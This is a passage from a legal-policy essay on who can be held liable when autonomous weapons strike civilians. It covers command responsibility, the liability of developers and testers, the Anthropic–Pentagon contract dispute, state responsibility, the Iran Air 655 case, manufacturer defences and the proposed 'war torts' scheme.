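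Spadaro replies that armed forces make the same decisions about every weapon, and that nobody treats other weapons as subordinates. Article 28 also requires superiors to punish offenders or refer them to the authorities. A commander can reprogram a weapon or switch it off, but cannot discipline it or send it for trial.

A weapon also cannot have the intent that the crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias think the prohibited act is enough to make the commander liable, just as a commander may be liable for failing to prevent a killing by a soldier whom a court excuses because of diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the required intent. In her view, someone under the commander must have committed, or been about to commit, a crime with all its elements.

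This requirement matters even if everyone agrees that the weapon is only a weapon. Take three operators whose munitions each destroy a bus:

- The first recognized the bus and attacked it anyway. A commander who should have known of the plan and did nothing can be liable.
- The second believed a display that labelled the bus a tank. This operator committed no war crime, so the commander is not liable under Article 28, however careless the supervision was.
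- The third knew of a 20% risk and accepted it. Under the Rome Statute, the result is probably the same as for the second. A national court that applied Additional Protocol I's broader standard might find a crime, and could then consider the commander's failure to prevent it.

A prosecutor can therefore use the lower standard for commanders only after meeting the higher one for a subordinate. The 2026 Lieber Institute article overlooks this difficulty when it presents command responsibility as a key mechanism that covers "a system under their control", though it acknowledges elsewhere that the doctrine hardly fits weapons that operate independently.

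Spadaro sees more scope for liability after a first mistake. The first wrongful strike may be an accident, but it puts the commander and the operator on notice, and the commander may then have to stop using the weapon until engineers have corrected it. This duty is sensible, but breaching it will not always lead to a conviction. If the fault recurs in one mission out of 20, an operator who uses the weapon again is still far from certain that it will attack civilians, so there may be no crime under the Rome Statute for the commander to prevent.

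### Extending command responsibility

States could extend the doctrine to weapons by amending the Rome Statute or writing a new treaty. They could also change their military manuals and penal codes, which might eventually change customary law.

Any extension would need a new test of effective control. According to Bo and colleagues, one proposed test is whether the commander can constantly monitor the weapon, change its instructions and switch it off. Under this test, a commander with a good radio link could be liable, while one who released a weapon that nobody could contact might escape liability, even though the second commander will often have taken the greater risk.

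Extending Article 28 could also be unfair to commanders. On the prevailing view, the article makes a superior responsible for the subordinate's crime, not for a separate offence of poor supervision. Under an extended version, a commander who carelessly failed to read a report could be convicted of attacking civilians. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Spadaro quotes, thinks it would be unjust to make commanders criminally liable for a weapon's actions that they can "neither predict nor punish". That objection is convincing when the failure was unforeseeable, but much less so if the commander had been warned.

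### An offence of reckless deployment

A state could instead create a separate offence for commanders who recklessly deploy an autonomous weapon. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused authorized the mission, knew of a substantial risk that it would lead to an unlawful attack, and had no adequate reason to take that risk. The offence would have to be limited to unlawful attacks because the rule of proportionality permits some attacks that will foreseeably kill civilians.

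Under this offence, commanders could be convicted for their own decisions even if none of their subordinates had committed a crime. For example, a commander might read that the weapon described earlier failed in 0.1% of attacks in open country and 5% in towns, then send it into a town to destroy an empty supply lorry even though a safer weapon is available. A 5% risk is too low to prove that the commander intended to attack civilians, but it could be enough to prove recklessness.

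A commander who never opened the test report might escape liability, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. To avoid rewarding ignorance, legislators could add a lesser offence of negligent deployment. Bo and colleagues note that some states already criminalize certain war crimes committed through negligence. But prosecutors would know how the mission ended, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. It would be safer to limit the offence to breaches of clear duties, such as the duty to read the weapon's approved operating conditions.

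Legislators would also have to decide whether a commander's recklessness is a crime only if someone dies. If it is, two commanders could take the same risk and only the one whose mission killed someone would face trial. If a death isn't required, courts could punish a commander for a reckless mission that harmed nobody, but prosecutors would seldom hear of such missions.

An offence of reckless deployment seems better than stretching command responsibility, because it describes what the commander did wrong and could carry a suitable sentence. A state could adopt the offence without waiting for an international agreement, but it would still have to be willing to prosecute its own officers.

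### What aiding and abetting requires

The people who supervised the weapon before use did not order the attack, so a prosecutor would probably accuse them of aiding and abetting it. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, this charge requires that someone committed or attempted a war crime and that the accused assisted, for instance by providing the means, "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. International tribunals have also required the assistance to have a substantial effect, though lawyers disagree about what counts as substantial.

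The purpose requirement is stricter than some earlier law. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. It convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, who both knew that the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn, after the court's legal adviser said that knowledge alone could not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the supply. Many engineers and testers similarly have little power over whether a weapon is supplied, and few know of any planned crime.

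Article 25 also covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a shared criminal purpose. They can be liable if they know what the group intends, even if they do not share its aim. This could apply to a developer who equips a unit knowing that it plans to massacre civilians, but not to one whose customer makes an honest mistake.

Developers can be liable for assisting a crime even if they did their work long before it. But war crimes must be connected to an armed conflict, and Bo and colleagues think this connection could be difficult to prove if developers finished their work before the conflict began. A longer gap between the work and the crime also makes it harder to show that the developers expected a particular crime.

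### Testers, lawyers, officials and engineers

Suppose a tester runs 300 trials, sees the weapon attack a bus in one of them, and leaves that trial out of the report to keep the programme on schedule. The commander trusts the report and uses the weapon, which destroys a bus. To convict the tester of aiding and abetting, a prosecutor would have to prove that a war crime occurred and that the tester meant to assist it. Both are unlikely, because the commander relied on the report in good faith and the tester only wanted to meet a deadline. Laws against fraud or false official statements would fit better because they punish the lie itself.

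The lawyer who approved the weapon might be guilty if they wrote a false opinion to help forces commit crimes, but an honest mistake is not enough. The lawyer may also have approved the weapon years before the attack, for use in different conditions. Bo and colleagues consider whether people could be liable for helping to develop a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, but there is no settled basis for deciding when an autonomous weapon meets that description.

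To convict an official for waiving a review, the prosecutor would have to show that the official did so to make a crime easier to commit. The official would cite an urgent military need and the testing and legal review that a waiver leaves in place. The official could face greater legal risk later, as a civilian superior, if they have effective control over the forces using the weapon, learn that those forces are deliberately attacking civilians, and do nothing.

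An engineer whose training data neglected tractors did poor work, but to be guilty of aiding and abetting, the engineer would have to have chosen the data to help someone commit a crime. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Boutin writes that a programmer who intentionally makes a weapon violate the law could certainly be liable, but that criminal charges for anything less would probably be scapegoating. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) similarly limits the direct liability of programmers, designers and manufacturers to wilful contributions. An engineer who works with a unit during a war is easier to prosecute. If the commander wants to attack civilians and the engineer knowingly widens the target profile for that purpose, the engineer cannot plead distance from the attack or lack of intent.

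Dividing work among several people can prevent a conviction even where the organization as a whole had enough information to foresee the harm. For example, an engineer might know that the training data contained no images taken in rain, and a tester might know that the weapon once failed in rain. A lawyer might assume that the weapon will be used in dry conditions, while an official knows that the unit is going somewhere wet. Criminal courts judge each person's own state of mind, so they cannot combine what the four people knew to establish that any one of them had the mental state the crime requires.

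Bo and colleagues recommend that states clarify the standards of knowledge, conduct and care they expect from each group. A military tester with a written duty to report every failure could then face discipline for leaving one out, even if the weapon never harmed anyone. For developers outside the armed forces, Boutin prefers civil liability, which the next section covers.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

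A developer can also try to prevent a dangerous use before it happens. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to do this by contract. Claude is a general-purpose model that could become part of a weapon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute.

US defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other uses, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

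On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing business with it.

The government argued that a supplier should not restrict lawful military use. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The democratic case for this position is serious, because voters can replace a president but not a company's executives. Private limits could also cause problems in combat.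 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It said its limits reflected how Claude behaves and fails. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. At the appeal hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a product that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

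Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its powers under a procurement law. It found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The court also said the Pentagon could choose another supplier. A week later, Michael said Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

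On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

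The rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, not whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Anthropic's limits were also a weak safeguard, because the company could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI had received contracts of up to $200 million each, the same maximum as Anthropic.

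The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve particular missions, and weaker against one that warns about what its product can do. The developer may know better than the buyer how predictable its model is. A contract could require the developer to state the situations in which it considers its model unreliable, and require a named official to sign before forces use it in them. The military would keep the final decision and have a record of who accepted the risk. This would not satisfy a company that objects to autonomous weapons on principle.

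## Investigation, state responsibility and compensation

A state can owe compensation for a wrongful strike even if no operator, commander or developer has committed a crime. But investigators first have to find out what the weapon did and why. There is no pilot to question about the choice of target, so they have to reconstruct it from records.

### Records of a strike

Suppose a loitering munition sent against tanks destroys a civilian bus. These records would help investigators explain why.

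| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether the weapon ran the program that testers and reviewers had approved, and how high its threshold for attack was |
| Sensor data and target score | What the weapon detected, and how close it came to leaving the bus alone |
| Mission limits | The area, time and types of target that the commander allowed |
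| Operator's display and actions | What the operator could see, and whether there was time to stop the attack |
| Test reports and legal review | Whether anyone already knew of the fault or had ruled out this use |

Investigators have to compare these records. If the stored image plainly shows a bus and the testers had used hardly any buses, the mistake probably began in training or testing. If the weapon struck outside the commander's limits, someone may have entered the wrong coordinates, or the enemy may have sent false position signals. The clocks that time the records also have to agree. In the earlier example, an operator could stop a diving drone until three seconds before impact. If the drone's clock and the operator's console are five seconds apart, investigators may be unable to tell whether the operator pressed the button in time.

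A munition that explodes on its target destroys the data stored on it. It can transmit a last image and target score before impact, but not if the enemy is jamming the link. The army can limit the loss by saving a copy of the software and mission settings before launch. Investigators could then run the same software on images of similar buses to learn whether it tends to mistake buses for tanks, but they would not learn what it detected that day.

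If the enemy controls the area, investigators cannot collect fragments, examine the bus or speak freely to survivors. They have to rely on satellite images, videos and reports from journalists or aid workers. The enemy may also have reason to exaggerate the number of deaths or hide the fact that a military vehicle was parked nearby.

When software learns from data, investigators may know that it scored the bus as a tank but not why. They can test possible reasons by altering the stored image, for example by hiding the luggage on the roof, and checking whether the score falls. They need the exact version of the software to do this, and if the weapon was still learning in flight, that version may have existed only on board.

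Investigators do not always need a full explanation of a weapon's failure to judge whether the army was careless. It may be enough to establish that the army used the weapon in heavy rain when nobody had tested it in rain. Engineers need to know more because they have to correct the fault. Human Rights Watch objected in January 2026 when CCW negotiators deleted a requirement that the effects of these weapons be "traceable and explainable".

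### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and either try them or hand them over for trial. Commanders must also report breaches to the authorities. These duties arise when a violation is suspected, so an army that immediately describes a strike as a technical failure may see no need to investigate further.

Human rights law can require more. After a German officer ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in 2009, killing many civilians, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that Germany had a duty to investigate effectively and had done so. But states disagree about how far human rights treaties apply to attacks abroad, and the United States denies that the main human rights treaty it has joined applies abroad.

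The armed forces usually investigate their own strikes. They have the security clearances and the data. An investigator from outside the chain of command would be more independent, but would still need technical help from someone other than the manufacturer.

Before a state can investigate a strike or compensate its victims, someone has to connect a report of, for example, a burning bus with a munition that another unit launched two hours earlier. In 2022 the US Department of Defense adopted a plan for this work, with specialist staff to assess reports of civilian harm, including reports from outside the military. Congress wrote a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law the same year. In March 2025 the press reported that the department planned to close both this centre and the policy office for civilian harm. Closing these offices would not remove the legal duty to investigate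 suspected war crimes. But with fewer people to check the first reports, more strikes may go uninvestigated, especially autonomous strikes that no pilot saw.

### From an unlawful act to reparation

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules of state responsibility. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) applies them to military AI. A claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached one of its international obligations. The state must then make reparation.

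*Attribution* is usually the easy part of establishing state responsibility. Armed forces are organs of the state, and Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything their members do, even against orders. The weapon does not need legal personality, because the army's decision to use it is already an act of the state. Boutin asks whether conduct is still attributable if the operator had too little control over it, and thinks it arguably is where a person supervises the weapon. Deploying a weapon that nobody can supervise is still the army's decision, so it would be odd if less supervision reduced the state's responsibility.

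Attribution is harder if a state supplies autonomous weapons to an armed group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, required the state to have "effective control" over the operations in which the violations occurred. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control", such as helping to organize and plan the group's military activity. Zigane prefers this looser test for AI weapons because it is hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. But the ICJ rejected it for state responsibility in 2007, so a claimant there would probably have to meet the stricter test. A state that helps another state's army can also be responsible, for example if it supplies targeting data knowing that the army will use it unlawfully.

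What counts as a breach depends on the particular rule. The claimant does not have to identify a guilty soldier, and several people's small mistakes can add up to a failure by the state.

*Reparation* means restoring the earlier situation as far as possible. The state can pay to replace a bus and compensate relatives for lost income. If money cannot repair some of the harm, the state may have to acknowledge the breach, express regret or formally apologize.

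### Is an unforeseeable malfunction a breach?

International law has no general requirement that a state must have acted intentionally or carelessly to be responsible for a breach. A state breaches some obligations as soon as a certain result occurs, while others require only reasonable effort. The rules on precautions and proportionality seem to require only reasonable effort, because they refer to *feasible* steps and *expected* harm. An army that made that effort has probably broken neither rule if a hidden fault then sends its munition into a bus.

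The rule of distinction, which forbids making civilians the object of an attack, is less clear. A lawyer for the victims could argue that the state broke the rule because its weapon selected and struck a civilian bus. The state could reply that it directed its attack at tanks. Governments generally hold that a soldier's honest mistake does not break the rule, and they would presumably say the same about a machine's mistake.

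Few malfunctions are completely unforeseeable. An army that knows its weapon's failure rate can expect some failures, even if it cannot predict which munitions will fail. After the first accident, it also knows that more could follow.

The breach may also have occurred long before the strike. Boutin argues that states have duties of diligence while developing and buying weapons, and that a state can breach these duties before the weapon has harmed anyone. If officials accepted 30 trials where thousands were feasible, the victims could rely on that decision instead of trying to prove that the strike itself was unlawful.

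A case from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia shows that a state can be liable for harming civilians without proof that it meant to. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood around a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele. The claims commission that the two countries set up after the war was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians, but in 2004 it held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions. A similar body could examine how an army tested and used an autonomous weapon. But if the army had taken all feasible precautions, the victims' relatives might have no claim.

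### Why victims seldom have a court

Even relatives with a strong claim may find no court that can hear it. If they sue in their own country, a foreign state can usually plead immunity for acts of its armed forces. The ICJ upheld this rule in 2012, when it found that Italy had broken international law by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

Suing in the attacking state's courts is often no easier. Relatives of people killed in the 2009 Kunduz airstrike sued Germany for compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected their claim in 2016, holding that German law on official liability did not cover military operations abroad.

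The ICJ hears only states, and only with their consent. When *War Torts* appeared in 2016, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. The victims' government may have political reasons not to sue. Because every state has a legal interest in the basic rules of humanitarian law, other governments can also demand that a state stop violating them, and can suspend arms exports. Zigane finds that governments are reluctant to restrict AI weapons because of alliances, military ties and the profits of the arms trade.

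One exception came in July 2025, when the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. But the Netherlands brought that case with a government's resources, and Russia, which left the Council of Europe in 2022, refuses to comply with the court's judgments.

### Iran Air Flight 655

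On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed the information to the crew. *War Torts* says that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as an F-14, but the official investigation blames people for the error. An operator had left an identification tool pointing at the area around the airport, where it may have picked up another aircraft's military signal. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the operator wrongly matched this signal to the airliner, although Aegis had detected the airliner's civilian signal.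 The captain then decided to fire, so Aegis was not acting as an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

The crew also told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the ship's computers had recorded their signals on magnetic tape, so investigators could check the testimony against the data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the sensor data was accurate. But it could not explain why one crew member reported a descent and three others believed it, and the tapes did not show what each person had looked at.

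Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* repeats a later explanation that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. If this is right, the crew's mistake resulted partly from how the system managed track numbers.

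Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that nobody on the ship was culpable. But he recommended changing its displays so that the captain could see the most important information, such as whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, in one place. A system can meet its specification and still be badly designed for use in battle. Crowe also argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility, because it had started the fight with the gunboats and let an airliner fly into it. The investigation was thorough about what happened on the ship, but the military was judging its own conduct in a dispute with an enemy.

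Several families sued in the United States. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), relatives of four passengers sued the government and 12 contractors in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The judge held that the conduct of the battle was a political question, which courts may not decide. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed on this point and held that courts can award damages for military decisions that injure civilians.

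The families in the Koohi case still lost. The US government can be sued for negligence only where Congress has consented, and the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". The judges held that this exclusion covers undeclared wars and would have applied even if the Vincennes had shot down the airliner deliberately. No evidence about Aegis or the crew could therefore have changed the outcome of the claim against the government.

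Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1989. The United States objected in 1991 that the court had no jurisdiction, but the two governments settled on 9 February 1996, before the judges had ruled on the objection. The ICJ's *Settlement Agreement* sets the total at $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. That averages about $249,000 per victim, although a separate annex set out how to distribute the money. The remaining $70 million settled other disputes between the two countries. According to Briscoe, in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, the State Department said none of the money would go to the Iranian government.

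In the settlement, the United States expressed "deep regret" but did not admit breaking the law, and the two governments agreed not to treat the settlement as a precedent. The court ended the case with an order on 22 February. The families received compensation more than seven years after the deaths, but no international court decided whether a state is responsible when its forces shoot down an airliner by mistake.

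### Suing the manufacturer

The Koohi families also sued the companies that supplied Aegis, claiming that defects in the system had contributed to the mistake. Private companies do not share the government's immunity, but the judges dismissed this claim too. They reasoned that in combat neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of care to the people the forces fire on, and that making the companies pay would create a duty that Congress had meant to exclude.

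The Supreme Court created a separate defence in 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine pilot had drowned in a crashed helicopter, and his father argued that its escape hatch should have opened inwards instead of outwards. The court held that a manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers it knew about. The table applies this test to an autonomous weapon that attacks a bus.

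| Cause of the mistake | Would the Boyle defence probably succeed? |
|---|---|
| The government insisted on a broad target profile after the company had warned that it matched some buses | Yes |
| The government specified the types of target but not the training data, and the company's data contained no buses | No |
| The government bought the company's standard model | Generally not |
| The company concealed a trial in which the weapon attacked a bus | No |

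A recent judgment makes it less certain that the broader protection in Koohi will last. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised him poorly. Winston Hencely, a soldier severely injured in the explosion, sued the company. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine judges on the United States Supreme Court allowed the suit to continue. They held that a contractor in a war zone is not protected from state negligence law for conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorized.

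Someone suing over a hidden software defect could argue that the government had not authorized the defect either. But Hencely was an American soldier on an American base, while the passengers on Flight 655 were on a plane the Navy had targeted. The majority did not discuss Koohi, so foreign victims of an autonomous weapon could still lose on the ground that nobody owed them a duty of care. The three dissenting judges warned that such trials could expose sensitive documents and force military commanders to testify about wartime decisions. This concern would be at least as serious if a court had to examine a weapon's target profile.

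Victims who got past these defences would still have to prove that the weapon was defective. This would be difficult because, as with the malaria drug discussed earlier, a single failure does not necessarily mean that the product fell below the required standard. The company and the army would hold the evidence, and the government could try to withhold it as a state secret, a defence that the contractors in the Nejad case also raised. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists manufacturers' immunity and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles to holding companies accountable.

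As Boutin argues, civil liability would suit careless developers better than criminal charges, but the government that bought the weapon may be better able to enforce it than the victims. The government has the test reports and the weapon's records. It could compensate the victims' relatives itself, then recover the money from the manufacturer under a warranty written into the purchase contract.

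### Voluntary payments

States often pay victims without admitting liability, in what lawyers call *ex gratia* payments. The United States offered one to the families of the Flight 655 victims within days, while insisting that it had acted lawfully. According to *War Torts*, the United States paid about $32 million to civilians and their families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. It also compensates people abroad for some damage that its forces cause, under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942, and officials have often found ways around the Act's exclusions.

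Such payments can reach a family in weeks and do not depend on finding the cause of the strike, which helps if the weapon has destroyed its own records. But the army that carried out the strike decides whether to pay and how much. Relatives normally cannot appeal, and they may receive money without learning why the weapon attacked.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* proposes making such payments a legal duty. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as injuring someone by driving carelessly. Under the proposal, states would be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law, which Crootof calls "war torts", whether or not anyone had committed a war crime. Liability for autonomous weapons would be strict, so the state would have to pay for the harm without proof that anyone was careless.

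Domestic law often applies strict liability to lawful but unusually dangerous activities, such as keeping a dangerous animal. Crootof views autonomous weapons similarly, because even careful users cannot eliminate the risk. It may also be nearly impossible to prove which designer, tester or operator was careless. Strict liability would affect how often states use the weapons as well as how carefully they use them. A state that is liable only for negligence pays nothing if it has taken reasonable care, even if it launches ten times as many weapons as it needs. Under strict liability, each additional launch increases the compensation the state can expect to pay.

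The original proposal defines a war tort as a serious *violation* of humanitarian law, but an unforeseeable malfunction may not violate any rule. Strict liability would not help the relatives if they first had to prove a breach that depends on carelessness. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, avoids this problem by extending the idea to lawful but unintended harm to civilians. That version would cover the bus whatever caused the failure, but would put a far greater burden on states.

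Crootof thinks that states might accept the proposal because paying for harm is less humiliating than admitting a crime. The United States was willing to pay for Flight 655 but not to accept Iran's description of it as a massacre. This example gives the proposal only weak support, because the United States agreed to a single payment on the express condition that it would set no precedent, which is almost the opposite of accepting a general duty.

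The judges in the Koohi case gave three reasons for keeping tort law out of combat, and critics could use all of them against war torts. Liability might make forces too cautious when they need to act boldly. It would compensate only a few victims of a war that harms countless others. And few Americans would want to punish soldiers for acting to save their own lives.

The last of these is a weak objection to Crootof's plan, because the state would pay, not the soldier. The worry about caution is also weaker for autonomous weapons, since much of the extra care would go into testing, procurement and planning. It matters more for a ship's missile defence, where officers who fear an expensive mistake might switch the system off and lose the ship.

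The objection about singling out victims is the most serious, because compensating only the victims of autonomous weapons also affects which weapons states choose. In the earlier example, soldiers make 20 wrongful strikes in 1,000 and autonomous weapons make 8. If each wrongful strike kills one person, and the state must pay $250,000 for every death an autonomous weapon causes but nothing for those soldiers cause by mistake, the army would save $2 million by choosing soldiers, and 12 more people would die. The broader 2022 proposal could remove this incentive by covering both kinds of strike, but it would cost states more, so fewer might agree to it.

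A rich state could also treat the payments as a price for killing civilians. Crootof would keep criminal law for deliberate and reckless attacks, but prosecutions are rare. A state that must pay regardless of fault also has less reason to find out what went wrong. States could address this by requiring a published inquiry as well as the payment. Relatives would still have to show whose weapon killed the victim, so even strict liability depends on the army keeping its records.

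Crootof suggests a special tribunal with jurisdiction only over autonomous weapons, which states might fear less than the ICJ. Independent officials could sue there on behalf of victims who have no money and whose governments prefer to stay silent. A single country could also begin by passing a law that lets its courts hear claims from anywhere, but claims against foreign governments would conflict with the state immunity that the ICJ upheld in 2012. A state could avoid this conflict by waiving its own immunity and letting people harmed by its autonomous weapons sue in its courts.

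## Which failures each approach catches and misses

A state can compensate victims' relatives without knowing why a weapon struck the wrong target, but it has to know the cause to prevent another such strike or decide who was at fault. In a hypothetical case, a commander releases a loitering munition for two hours to attack armoured vehicles. An operator watches its video and can stop an attack until three seconds before impact. After 80 minutes, the munition dives onto a civilian bus and kills the passengers.

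Some evidence about where supervision might fail comes from the Dutch army, which is experimenting with autonomous weapons. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, tested Verdiesen's framework against three policy documents and eleven interviews. Ten interviewees worked in or around the Dutch armed forces as policymakers, lawyers, commanders or AI specialists, and the other was a Ukrainian drone commander. The sample is small, the interviewees may have wanted to make their institution look good, and Schipper had no access to classified material. The army did not yet have fully operational weapons of this kind, so most answers describe expectations rather than experience. The interviews can show which gaps worry insiders, but not how often those gaps would lead to harm.

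### Six causes of the same strike

The software may not have been trained to recognize the bus. Suppose local buses have flat fronts and roof racks, the training images included no buses like that, and the software classified this one as a troop carrier. One of Schipper's interviewees feared a similar error with a school bus that had the same headlights as a certain tank. To prevent the strike, developers would have had to collect images of local traffic, and testers would have had to include that traffic in their trials. Another interviewee said the Dutch army had too little data for both full training and varied testing. A third suggested requiring at least five observations from different angles before the software identifies a target. That would remove many chance errors, but all five observations could be wrong if the training images included no such bus.

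Afterwards, the army could discipline an official who knew about the missing images and did nothing, and the ministry might have a warranty claim against the manufacturer. But if nobody had reason to think local buses looked unusual, there may be nobody to punish. The relatives would depend on a voluntary payment or a strict-liability scheme such as war torts.

In another version, testers had noticed that the munition often misclassified long vehicles at dusk, but their report never left the procurement agency. Supervision before use had identified the fault, but the commander never learned of it. Requiring the commander to sign a short list of known weaknesses before each release might have been enough. In the Netherlands, a single agency called COMMIT handles all contact with manufacturers, and Schipper warns that this separation could slow feedback between users and developers.

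A criminal case would be difficult, because the commander did not know about the weakness and the testers did not decide on the mission. An official whose job was to pass on the report could face discipline. The relatives' best claim would be against the state, since its armed forces had the information and failed to take a feasible precaution.

The case against an individual is clearer if reviewers approved the munition only for areas without civilian traffic and the commander sent it over a road to a market town. The reviewers had done their job, but someone still had to enforce their condition, for instance by having engineers program the munition not to arm outside an approved area. Schipper considers such rules relatively easy to supervise, because officials can compare the munition's position with the boundary without understanding how the software recognizes targets. They cannot check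 in the same way whether the software can tell a bus from a troop carrier.

A breach of the written condition could support disciplinary action, or a conviction in a state where reckless deployment is an offence, but it would not normally prove a war crime. If the condition is secret, the relatives may never learn that anyone broke it.

The operator may have seen the bus on the screen and done nothing. If the army had given the operator enough time, training and authority to stop an attack, as it should have before the mission, the operator has probably neglected a duty under military law. But an operator who was watching six munitions and noticed the bus with one second left could not have prevented the strike, and investigators should ask who set that workload.

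The munition may also have changed since the lawyers reviewed it. Three weeks before the strike, engineers issued an update that lowered the threshold for attack because the munition had been missing camouflaged vehicles. The new version found more of them but also attacked more buses. To catch this, someone had to recognize the update as a material change, repeat the relevant tests and send the weapon back for review. According to Schipper, the Dutch army had no formal trigger for a new review when software changed. Officials were discussing whether legal advisers in operational units could carry out quick reviews, so that urgent updates would not have to wait for the central committee. But these advisers might have few test results and would work alongside the commander who wanted the update.

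An official who released the update in breach of a clear rule could face discipline. Without such a rule, everyone involved might truthfully say they followed procedure. The state, if bound by Article 36, would still have had a duty to review the changed weapon.

Finally, the enemy may have wanted the munition to hit the bus. Suppose enemy soldiers discovered which heat pattern triggered an attack and secretly fitted the bus with burners that imitated it. Adversarial testers might have found this weakness, and the commander could have required a second type of sensor, but nobody can test every trick. One of Schipper's interviewees warned that an enemy who works out a weapon's fixed rules can manipulate it.

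The enemy officer who planned the deception might be guilty of attacking civilians through an unsuspecting operator, but a court may never be able to arrest that officer. The enemy's crime does not release the attacking state from its duty to take precautions. If the state took them, it may owe the relatives nothing for the first such strike. After that, its commanders know about the deception, so repeating the mission unchanged would be much harder to excuse.

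| Cause | What supervision had to do | Who could be liable | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus type missing from the training data | Collect images of local traffic and test with it | An official who ignored the gap; perhaps the manufacturer | A gap that nobody had reason to suspect |
| Known weakness did not reach the commander | Pass on the warning and record that the commander read it | An official who failed to pass it on; the state | Criminal liability, because nobody both knew of the weakness and ordered the mission |
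| Use outside the approved conditions | Enforce the limits through software or a second signature | The commander, mainly under military law | War crimes liability without intent; secret conditions |
| Operator saw the error but did not intervene | Provide enough time, training and authority to stop the attack | The operator, if intervention was possible | A workload or display that made intervention impossible |
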